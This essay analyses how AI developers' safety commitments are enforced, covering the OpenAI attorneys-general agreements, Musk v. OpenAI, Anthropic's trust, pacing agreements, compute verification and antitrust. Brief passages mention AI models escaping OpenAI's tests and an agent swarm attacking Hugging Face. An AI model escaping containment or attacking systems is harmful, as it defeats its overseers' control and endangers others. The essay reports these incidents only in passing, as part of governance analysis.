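A charity can charge for its services and own businesses, but it must use its assets for its stated purpose. If donors pay for a children's hospital, the directors can't turn it into a hotel, even if they all agree and the hotel would make more money. They may be able to sell the building, but only at a fair price, and the money must still go to sick children. OpenAI's main assets were its research and its staff. In 2019 it moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to a new for-profit subsidiary, according to the January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants'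 Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw).

The law relies mainly on state attorneys general to enforce the duties of those who run charities. The named beneficiaries of a family trust can sue a trustee who steals from them, but a charity's beneficiaries are usually a large and changing group, and none of them has much reason to pay for a lawsuit. If all of them could sue anyway, charities might spend donations on defending lawsuits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Delaware has this role because OpenAI incorporated there, and California has a similar one because OpenAI operates and holds charitable assets there.

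An attorney general may be too busy to act, so courts let a few other people sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), some trustees of a Los Angeles college sued the others for turning it into a conventional medical school. California's Supreme Court allowed the case because it saw no reason why people with a special interest in a charity shouldn't supplement the attorney general's work.

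### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's own board was the first enforcer of OpenAI's charitable mission. Its directors controlled the whole enterprise and owed their duty to that mission. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the for-profit arm but had no seat on the board.

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving the public no details. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, also signed it. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was set to return, and three of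 the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

Altman's dismissal was a good test of how much power the directors' legal authority gave them in practice. They had every legal right to dismiss him, and no shareholder could vote them out, but the employees and Microsoft could take most of the business elsewhere. A court order confirming the dismissal would have been little help, because charity law can keep a charity's assets in charitable use but can't make its staff stay. The dismissal was a less clear test of a safety veto. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that they dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because they were worried about safety.

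The consumer-rights group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit company since at least that month. An attorney general is harder to remove than a director, because OpenAI's staff and investors have no say in who holds the office.

### What the attorneys general obtained

According to The Fletcher School, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control over the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review that October, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated. In May 2025 OpenAI changed its plan and said the nonprofit would stay in charge.

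The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public benefit as well as the shareholders' money. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of it, worth some $130 billion at the time. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object. Bonta's terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, and Jennings published a summary of very similar ones:

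- **Control.** The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them, through a special class of stock.
- **Safety decisions.** On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all.
- **The safety committee.** The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
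- **Separate directors.** The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only the nonprofit.
- **Information.** Bonta's office can meet the company's senior staff every quarter and members of the nonprofit's board twice a year. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission.
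- **Notice.** The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' warning before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its special stock, or a headquarters outside California. Bonta can hire experts to review such a change and send the nonprofit the bill.

Some of these terms go further than any AI statute in the United States. SB 53, for example, does not forbid directors to consider profit. The safety committee's powers cover a model's development as well as its release.

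Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions across the two agreements and called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still contrary to the mission. Experts quoted in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) thought the for-profit company could still end up in charge in practice. Most of the directors sit on both boards, so largely the same people run the company and are supposed to supervise it for the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board can also give up its special stock, which would end several of the protections.

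Aguilar and Bracy (2026) complain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that no independent appraiser confirmed that the nonprofit had received fair value. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal, but its public summary doesn't give a valuation.

### If OpenAI breaks the terms

Disputes under the California agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. The agreement sets no penalty for a breach. Bonta could ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply, and could use his general powers over charities, which the agreement preserves. His decision not to object also depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, so he could reopen the matter if OpenAI had misled him.

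A compliance order is weak protection against a single bad decision. Suppose OpenAI gained $200 million by releasing a model over the safety committee's objection. If the only consequence was an order to obey the committee next time, OpenAI would keep the whole gain. More drastic remedies are too severe for small breaches. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, but she is unlikely to do so over one missed test.

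The attorneys general had much more power before they signed. OpenAI needed them not to object, because investors had made billions of dollars conditional on the restructuring. A lawsuit would have delayed it for months or years, and the threat of that delay probably put more pressure on OpenAI than any fine would have. Now that the restructuring is complete, the attorneys general have to win in court to get anything OpenAI doesn't want to give.

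### The first year

OpenAI has kept some of the promises that are easy to check. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board but not the company's on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors are now separate from the company.

The safety committee has also used its powers. Kolter testified in May that it had formally asked for two models to be delayed and had held up others by requesting more data (Not For Private Gain (2026)). When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). The two delays are some evidence of control, but Kolter also said that nobody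 had resisted them, so they don't show what would happen if the company did.

The Hugging Face breach was a harder case. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after taking a compromised tool offline. That was a safety and security decision, so the agreements allowed its directors to consider only the mission. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier escapes. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have any staff to help them supervise the company. The agreements don't define "safety and security," so if OpenAI treats restarting a test as routine engineering, the committee may never hear about the decision.

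Neither attorney general appears to have gone to court over the agreements by early December 2026. In July, Bonta's office confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, in reply to a records request from Aguilar and Bracy's coalition. The title page of his November lawsuit over the breach doesn't cite charity law, likely in part because the Unfair Competition Law provides monetary penalties and the agreement provides none.

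Other officials have also used ordinary consumer and financial law:

- In June, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data and child protection (Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).
- Ten asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's planned stock offering, partly because state pension funds would have to buy the shares (Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026)).
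- In October, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, a sign that it is more willing to investigate AI developers than its recent record suggested.

The charity agreements may have done more than the public knows, because officials who meet a company's managers four times a year can ask awkward questions in private without suing.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in federal court. His main claim was that his gifts had created a charitable trust, and that OpenAI broke the trust's terms by becoming a closed, profit-making business. He also claimed fraud and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at his expense), and accused Microsoft of helping the defendants.

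Musk first had to show that he had standing. OpenAI argued that a donor can't enforce a charitable trust, and that Musk had given the money through intermediaries, which owned it by the time it reached OpenAI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026. She relied on *Holt* and on a 2005 case in which a donor had paid for a professorship at UCLA and sued because the university didn't fill it as agreed. She reasoned that someone who gives money for a specific purpose has a special interest in that purpose, even if they give through an intermediary. A member of the public who had never donated would not have had that interest.

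Whether Musk's gifts created a trust was less clear. A gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, rather than for the charity's general purposes. Musk said that his gifts had a specific purpose and required OpenAI to stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. The judge called the trust question "a toss-up" in 2025, when she refused to block the restructuring before trial (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*).

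Some evidence supported Musk's version. In September 2017 he emailed his co-founders that they should either leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and Altman replied that he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a type of for-profit company.) But Musk had himself proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla.

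Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, 2026). After three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, May 18, 2026 (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk had three years to bring the trust claim, so he couldn't sue over a breach he knew or should have known about before August 2021. OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm in 2019, and in 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

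The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). No court appears to have ruled on an appeal by early December.

Time limits on lawsuits work better for a sudden breach, such as the sale of a hospital, than for a gradual one. OpenAI became commercial in steps over six years. If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI would have answered that the subsidiary capped investors' profits and served the mission. By the time the change was obvious, it was too late for a donor to sue. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so Bonta could in principle still have challenged the 2019 transfer when Musk could not.

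### A rival as the public's champion

Musk also owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI. Altman accused him of suing to help xAI (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)), and OpenAI's lawyer pointed out to the jury that Musk had set up xAI as a for-profit company. Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. Each of these would have hurt xAI's competitor, whether or not it benefited humanity.

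A selfish plaintiff can still have a good case. The law merchant relied on traders who complained because they had lost money, and few people other than Musk could have paid for this lawsuit. A plaintiff's motives matter more for how a case ends than for whether it is strong. A rival can drop a strong claim in return for a favorable business deal, and the public, whom the trust is supposed to protect, might get nothing. An attorney general could also drop a claim for political reasons, but would have to defend that decision to voters.

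The trial gave the public information that the agreements with the attorneys general hadn't. Brockman's notes became public because Musk's lawyers could demand them, and Kolter described the two delayed models under oath. A lawsuit can therefore help other enforcers even if it fails.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has never been a charity, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust is an attempt to get some of the same protection by contract. Under the terms Anthropic announced in 2023, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company hold a special class of stock that lets them choose some of the directors. They were due to choose a majority within about four years. The trustees also choose their own successors. Christiano was one of the first trustees, before he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board.

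Anthropic's trustees are more independent than most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, who also sit on the company's board, but the trustees' power is easier to take away. Most changes to the trust need their consent, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change its terms without that consent. Anthropic said it included this override because the trust was an experiment. The trust's written rules could therefore allow investors to defeat the trustees in a serious conflict, much as OpenAI's directors were defeated in 2023 without such a rule.

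The public can't enforce the trust. Its terms let the company and shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough sue, but they are the parties the trust is meant to restrain. No attorney general reviewed the trust or has to approve changes to it. If the trustees stopped using their power, it is hard to see who would complain.

Delaware law also lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI's company or Anthropic, sue its directors for failing to weigh its public benefit. They normally need to own 2% of the shares, but once the company is on a stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough, which a well-funded nonprofit could buy. The nonprofit would probably lose unless the directors had behaved outrageously, because the statute protects any informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could have made.

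| | Attorneys general and OpenAI | Musk's lawsuit | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the terms? | OpenAI wrote its purpose; the attorneys general negotiated the rest | OpenAI's founders and, by his account, Musk | Anthropic |
| Who sees the evidence? | The safety committee; the attorneys general, at meetings and on request | Both sides' lawyers, then the public at trial | The trustees and the directors they choose |
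| Who decides that there was a breach? | A court | A court | The trustees, in effect |
| What follows from a breach? | An order to comply; no set penalty | Damages and orders, if the suit is in time | New directors |
| Who pays the enforcer? | The public; the nonprofit pays for some experts | Musk | Probably Anthropic |

### Judging a purpose this broad

A judge can tell whether a hospital has become a hotel, but honest experts disagree about whether releasing a model in March instead of June benefits humanity, and courts rarely overrule directors on such questions. The 2025 agreements make enforcement easier by turning part of the purpose into terms that outsiders can check, such as who sits on which board and who can stop a release. However, a breach of the central term, that directors must consider only the mission, is still almost impossible to prove unless someone writes down the real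 reason for a decision.

Charity regulators are better equipped to investigate financial conflicts of interest than AI safety. *OpenAI Report Card* lists deals between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders own shares, including a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. Contracts and shareholdings leave records, and charity regulators have long experience with conflicts of interest but much less with AI. Bonta can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense only for changes that require 21 days' notice, so he would need his own budget to find out whether a model was safe to release.

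The attorneys general also have other goals. Both are elected, and a large company brings a state jobs and tax revenue. Bonta's agreement opens with several paragraphs about what OpenAI does for California's economy, and its first term keeps the headquarters there. The nonprofit must give the same 21 days' notice to move the company to Texas as to change its mission. An official who wants OpenAI to stay and grow has a reason to avoid fighting it over safety.

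A company can't draft its way around a broad purpose as easily as it can around detailed rules. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new safety framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code. Not For Private Gain found it narrower than OpenAI's older, voluntary framework. For example, the older framework provides for outside testing of models, while the new one provides only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. OpenAI's duty to put its mission first still applies to anything the new framework leaves out.

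The best defense of the attorneys general is that they got binding terms from a frontier developer without new legislation. Two state offices used old charity laws to stop OpenAI from ending its nonprofit's control and to give a safety committee the power to halt a release. California's legislature spent about as long on SB 813 as the attorneys general spent on OpenAI, and the bill doesn't require developers to do anything. But the method only works on a developer that started as a charity and needs official consent to restructure. Google, Meta and xAI are not charities, and founders who have seen OpenAI's experience will probably not set up their next AI company as one.

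## Agreements between rival developers to slow down

A developer acting alone will find it harder to keep a promise to slow down than a promise to run a safety test, because customers, staff and investors may move to a competitor that doesn't slow down. In the summer and fall of 2026, employees and then chief executives of the leading developers called for the industry to slow down together. The developers have no binding agreement so far. Competition law may forbid one, and nobody has the job of checking that each company complies.

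### From an open letter to an outline of a law

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Their reason was that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company.

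A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). By September, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards (Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

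On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. The plan had three steps: each developer would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Pacing would not mean halting training. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

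Amodei followed this on November 30 with an outline of legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. It would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can check the results.

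Anthropic has started to slow down by itself, on a smaller scale. It will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into better models. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

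### Why neither side slows down alone

Suppose two developers each choose whether to pace or to race, with these invented payoffs:

| | Other developer paces | Other developer races |
|---|---|---|
| You pace | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4 | 1 |

If the other developer slows down, you get 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down too. If it races, you get 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better by 1 either way, so both developers race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both slowing down.

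Now add an outsider who catches a racer with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F*. Racing then pays 4 − *pF* against a developer that paces, and 1 − *pF* against one that races. Pacing is the better choice in both cases once

*p* × *F* > 1.

This is the usual deterrence condition, with the gain from a breach set at 1. If the outsider catches a racer a quarter of the time, the penalty has to exceed 4, which is everything a lone racer earns. If it catches a racer four times in five, a penalty just above 1.25 is enough. Above the threshold, pacing is a developer's best choice whatever its competitor does, so it no longer needs to trust the competitor.

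The developers could also try to police each other. If one catches the other racing and responds by racing for one round, the cheater gets 1 in that round instead of 3. This loss of 2 deters cheating if the chance of being caught is above one half, ignoring any discount for delay, and a longer punishment would work even if the chance were lower. But the cheater may use its lead to speed up its own research. By the time the other developer notices, it may be too far behind for its retaliation to hurt.

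The payoffs may be wrong, however. A developer that fears a catastrophe might not want to race even if it could do so alone. If this fear reduces the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, each developer does best by matching the other's choice, and should pace if it thinks there is a better than even chance that its competitor will. The developers then need good evidence about each other rather than a penalty, and embedded evaluators might supply it.

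Anthropic's conduct fits something between the two games. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company gave something up. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters comparison of Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait with the 60 to 90 days the company wants the law to impose on everyone. Anthropic will wait about a sixth to a quarter as long alone as it says it would alongside its competitors. It was also ahead of them when it made these choices, and a developer in second place might be unwilling to wait even two weeks.

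### What an enforcer would have to check

To enforce the waiting period, an outsider needs to know when training ended, whether the new model is much stronger than the last one, and what the company's staff did with it during the wait. The end date could come from a log, if the rule defines the end of training. Judging whether the model is much stronger requires a threshold, such as a set gain in points on agreed tests. Staff use is the hardest to check, because an engineer may spend an afternoon using the model both to fix a customer's software and to improve the code that trains its successor. An enforcer would need records of how the company uses its own models, and probably interviews with staff. METR's current access to Anthropic might be enough for this, but most developers give outsiders much less.

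A limit on the size of training runs would require different evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) studied how to verify rules on computing that uses thousands of AI chips for months. They write that the verifier must first confirm that the developer has described its declared uses accurately and that the models involved pass the required tests. The verifier must then confirm that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centers.

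They describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers because each could in principle verify compliance alone:

| Source | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | What each chip ran, from logs that the verifier can analyze without seeing secrets |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data passing between chips matches the declared work |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work adds up to the total that the site performed |
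| Whistleblower programs | Any violation that an employee knows about and reports |
| Interviews with staff | Whether employees' accounts agree with each other and with the records |
| National intelligence | Activity that nobody declared, including hidden data centers |

The last three need little new technology, but how well they work depends on who knows about a violation and who is willing to talk. The first three need a good deal of research. For example, nobody yet has a proven way to confirm from network data that a group of chips ran only the work its owner declared. Engineers also need better ways to predict how much power a job should use, and small computing clusters that both sides trust to repeat parts of a training run.

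Adding up the computing a developer uses is fairly practical because large runs need so much of it. A modern AI chip might manage 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations, the size at which Illinois's audit duty begins, would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips for 96 days. If a company rents its chips, a run of that size would almost certainly show up as a large bill.

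Such bills are among the few kinds of evidence ready for use now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware, and gave its top rating to cloud companies' billing records and to power readings used for rough estimates. Software that sorts computing jobs by type has identified AI training with 95% accuracy where the cloud company cooperates. That is accurate enough to help decide where to look, but not to prove a breach. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs were AI training, a tool that was 95% accurate on both kinds of job would correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag 49.

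Meters inside the chips would give much better evidence, but they exist only as designs. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. A slowdown that begins in 2027 would therefore have to rely on records and people.

Most work on verification concerns training, but Amodei's waiting period concerns use. In a second paper, *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling models after training. Commercial companies were already using the basic technology for 15 of them. These ratings assume that the model's operator cooperates, and Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate when the operator is a powerful state.

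Even perfect verification would show only that a developer obeyed the rule. Baker and colleagues point out that somebody still has to show that a limit on computing, or a maximum score on a test of dangerous abilities, makes the world safer. An enforcer doesn't always have to prove the breach itself. In nuclear agreements, a country's refusal to cooperate with inspectors can count as a sign that it has broken the rules. An agreement on AI could likewise make it a breach to withhold usage records, and withholding them is far easier to prove than what they would have shown.

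### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal between rivals to improve their products more slowly could well violate it. A concern for safety is not a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The US Supreme Court held that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous in a given field.

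Antitrust law has protected the public from similar pacts. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A pact to hold back dangerous AI abilities has a much better purpose, but it would also be an agreement between rivals to limit technical progress, so an exemption broad enough to allow it might also allow pacts like the carmakers'.

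On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They want triple damages and a court order against the slowdown. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a "narrow waiver" from the government, and Altman had replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

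Plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay may not amount to one. But OpenAI's policy chief also confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Even a weak case changes developers' incentives. Suppose the prospect of such suits lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5 if it paces under an agreement, but has no effect if it races. The payoff from pacing together then falls from 3 to 2.5, and the expected penalty for racing has to exceed 1.5 instead of 1 to deter it. Outside enforcement through these suits would therefore make the safety agreement harder to sustain.

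Companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). They may not need one for all their plans. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, a company can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, although a favorable answer doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. The Defense Production Act goes further by letting the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defense and giving those who follow them a defense against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

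Developers could also make their promises to an outsider instead of to each other. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from 2023, describes several ways for developers to stop together when tests reveal dangerous abilities. In one, a single auditor tests every participant's models, and each participant agrees to pause if the auditor finds such abilities. This would give the pact an enforcer and keep the companies from discussing release dates directly. It wouldn't remove the legal risk, because courts sometimes treat matching contracts with one middleman as a single agreement among the rivals.

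The safest route is a statute that sets the limit itself. A company that waits 90 days because the law requires it has made no agreement with its competitors. Companies may also lobby for such a law together, and the *Buist* plaintiffs say they don't object to that. This is a good reason for Amodei's move from an industry agreement in September to legislation in November.

### Who gains from a slower race

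Critics suspect that the leading developers want rules that would keep them in the lead. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry" against challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Left-wing opponents of monopoly have made the same charge. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

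The charge is more convincing against some parts of the plan than others. If every developer slowed by the same proportion, their ranking would stay the same, which would benefit the leader. Audits and resident evaluators also cost a small company a larger share of its income. But a wait that applies only to models much stronger than earlier ones falls mostly on the leader and gives the others time to catch up. Critics could therefore look at whether each threshold catches companies years behind the frontier, which would protect the leaders from competition, or only the most advanced models.

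Amodei has also declined two benefits that an industry trying to capture its regulator would normally want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits. By contrast, the federal bills that rely on independent verification organizations would override state law.

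### No court over both countries

A US statute could bind Anthropic and Google, but not a developer in China, and no government has authority over both countries. The closest thing to one is the United Nations Security Council, where each country can veto any measure against itself. International courts can decide who broke an agreement, but they can't make a powerful country comply. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted illegally against Nicaragua. The United States refused to comply and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to do so.

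An agreement between the two countries would therefore have to be self-enforcing. Inspectors could still help by making violations more likely to be detected. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American and Soviet inspectors each lived beside one of the other country's missile factories for 13 years, an arrangement similar to embedded evaluation. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied. No judge ruled on the accusation, and the only penalty available under the treaty was to end it.

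In the game above, ending the agreement lowers a cheat's payoff by 2 in each later round. Trade could add to this penalty. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and other countries, and Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could replace some blanket bans. China might then gain chips by complying and lose them by cheating. Amodei, however, wants to keep export controls while seeking an agreement. That would preserve the American lead but forgo the most obvious reward for complying.

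| | Pact among US developers | Amodei's proposed law | US–China agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the terms? | The developers | Congress | The two governments |
| Who sees the evidence? | Evaluators whom each developer admits | Outside testers and embedded evaluators | Inspectors and intelligence agencies |
| Who decides that there was a breach? | Each developer, for itself | Government, presumably subject to the courts | Each government, for itself |
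| What follows from a breach? | The others start racing again | Government can block training | Withdrawal, perhaps trade restrictions |
| Who pays the enforcer? | Donors or developers | Not settled | Each government |

The evidence is weakest for agreements between parties that trust each other least. Ansari found that the tools a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips, are the furthest from ready. They also carry risks. If a device that monitors a country's chips could also switch them off, whoever controlled it would have great power over that country's economy. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

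### The case against slowing down

Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely. His support for pacing is recent. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems that researchers now need to study. He would spend the time gained by slowing down now on alignment, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

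The objection about China applies to pacing as well as to a pause. Suppose each generation of models takes six months to build and the law adds the full 60 to 90 days every time. After four generations, American developers would be 8 to 12 months behind where they would have been without the law. The actual delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. But if Chinese developers don't slow down and the American lead is shorter than the delay, American developers would eventually lose their lead.

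According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways, including through three bills on chips. The two parts of the policy depend on each other. American developers will have time to wait if the chip controls work, but if the controls fail, the government will be under pressure to shorten the wait just when competition makes developers most tempted to cut corners.

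Others think the plan does too little. Mowshowitz supports most of the proposed law, but objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful engineering can make the risks very small. If engineering can't do that, a delay of 90 days per generation only postpones the problem. Three lawmakers who wrote state AI safety laws had asked for more in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on September 4. They wanted developers to coordinate until progress on alignment and safety caught up, so the length of the slowdown would depend on results rather than a fixed period. An enforcer would find that condition much harder to police, for the same reason that "safe enough" is hard to prove in court.

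For now, the political obstacle is larger than the technical ones. Trump rejected the September calls and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". The Accord he signed with the developers later that month does not limit their pace.
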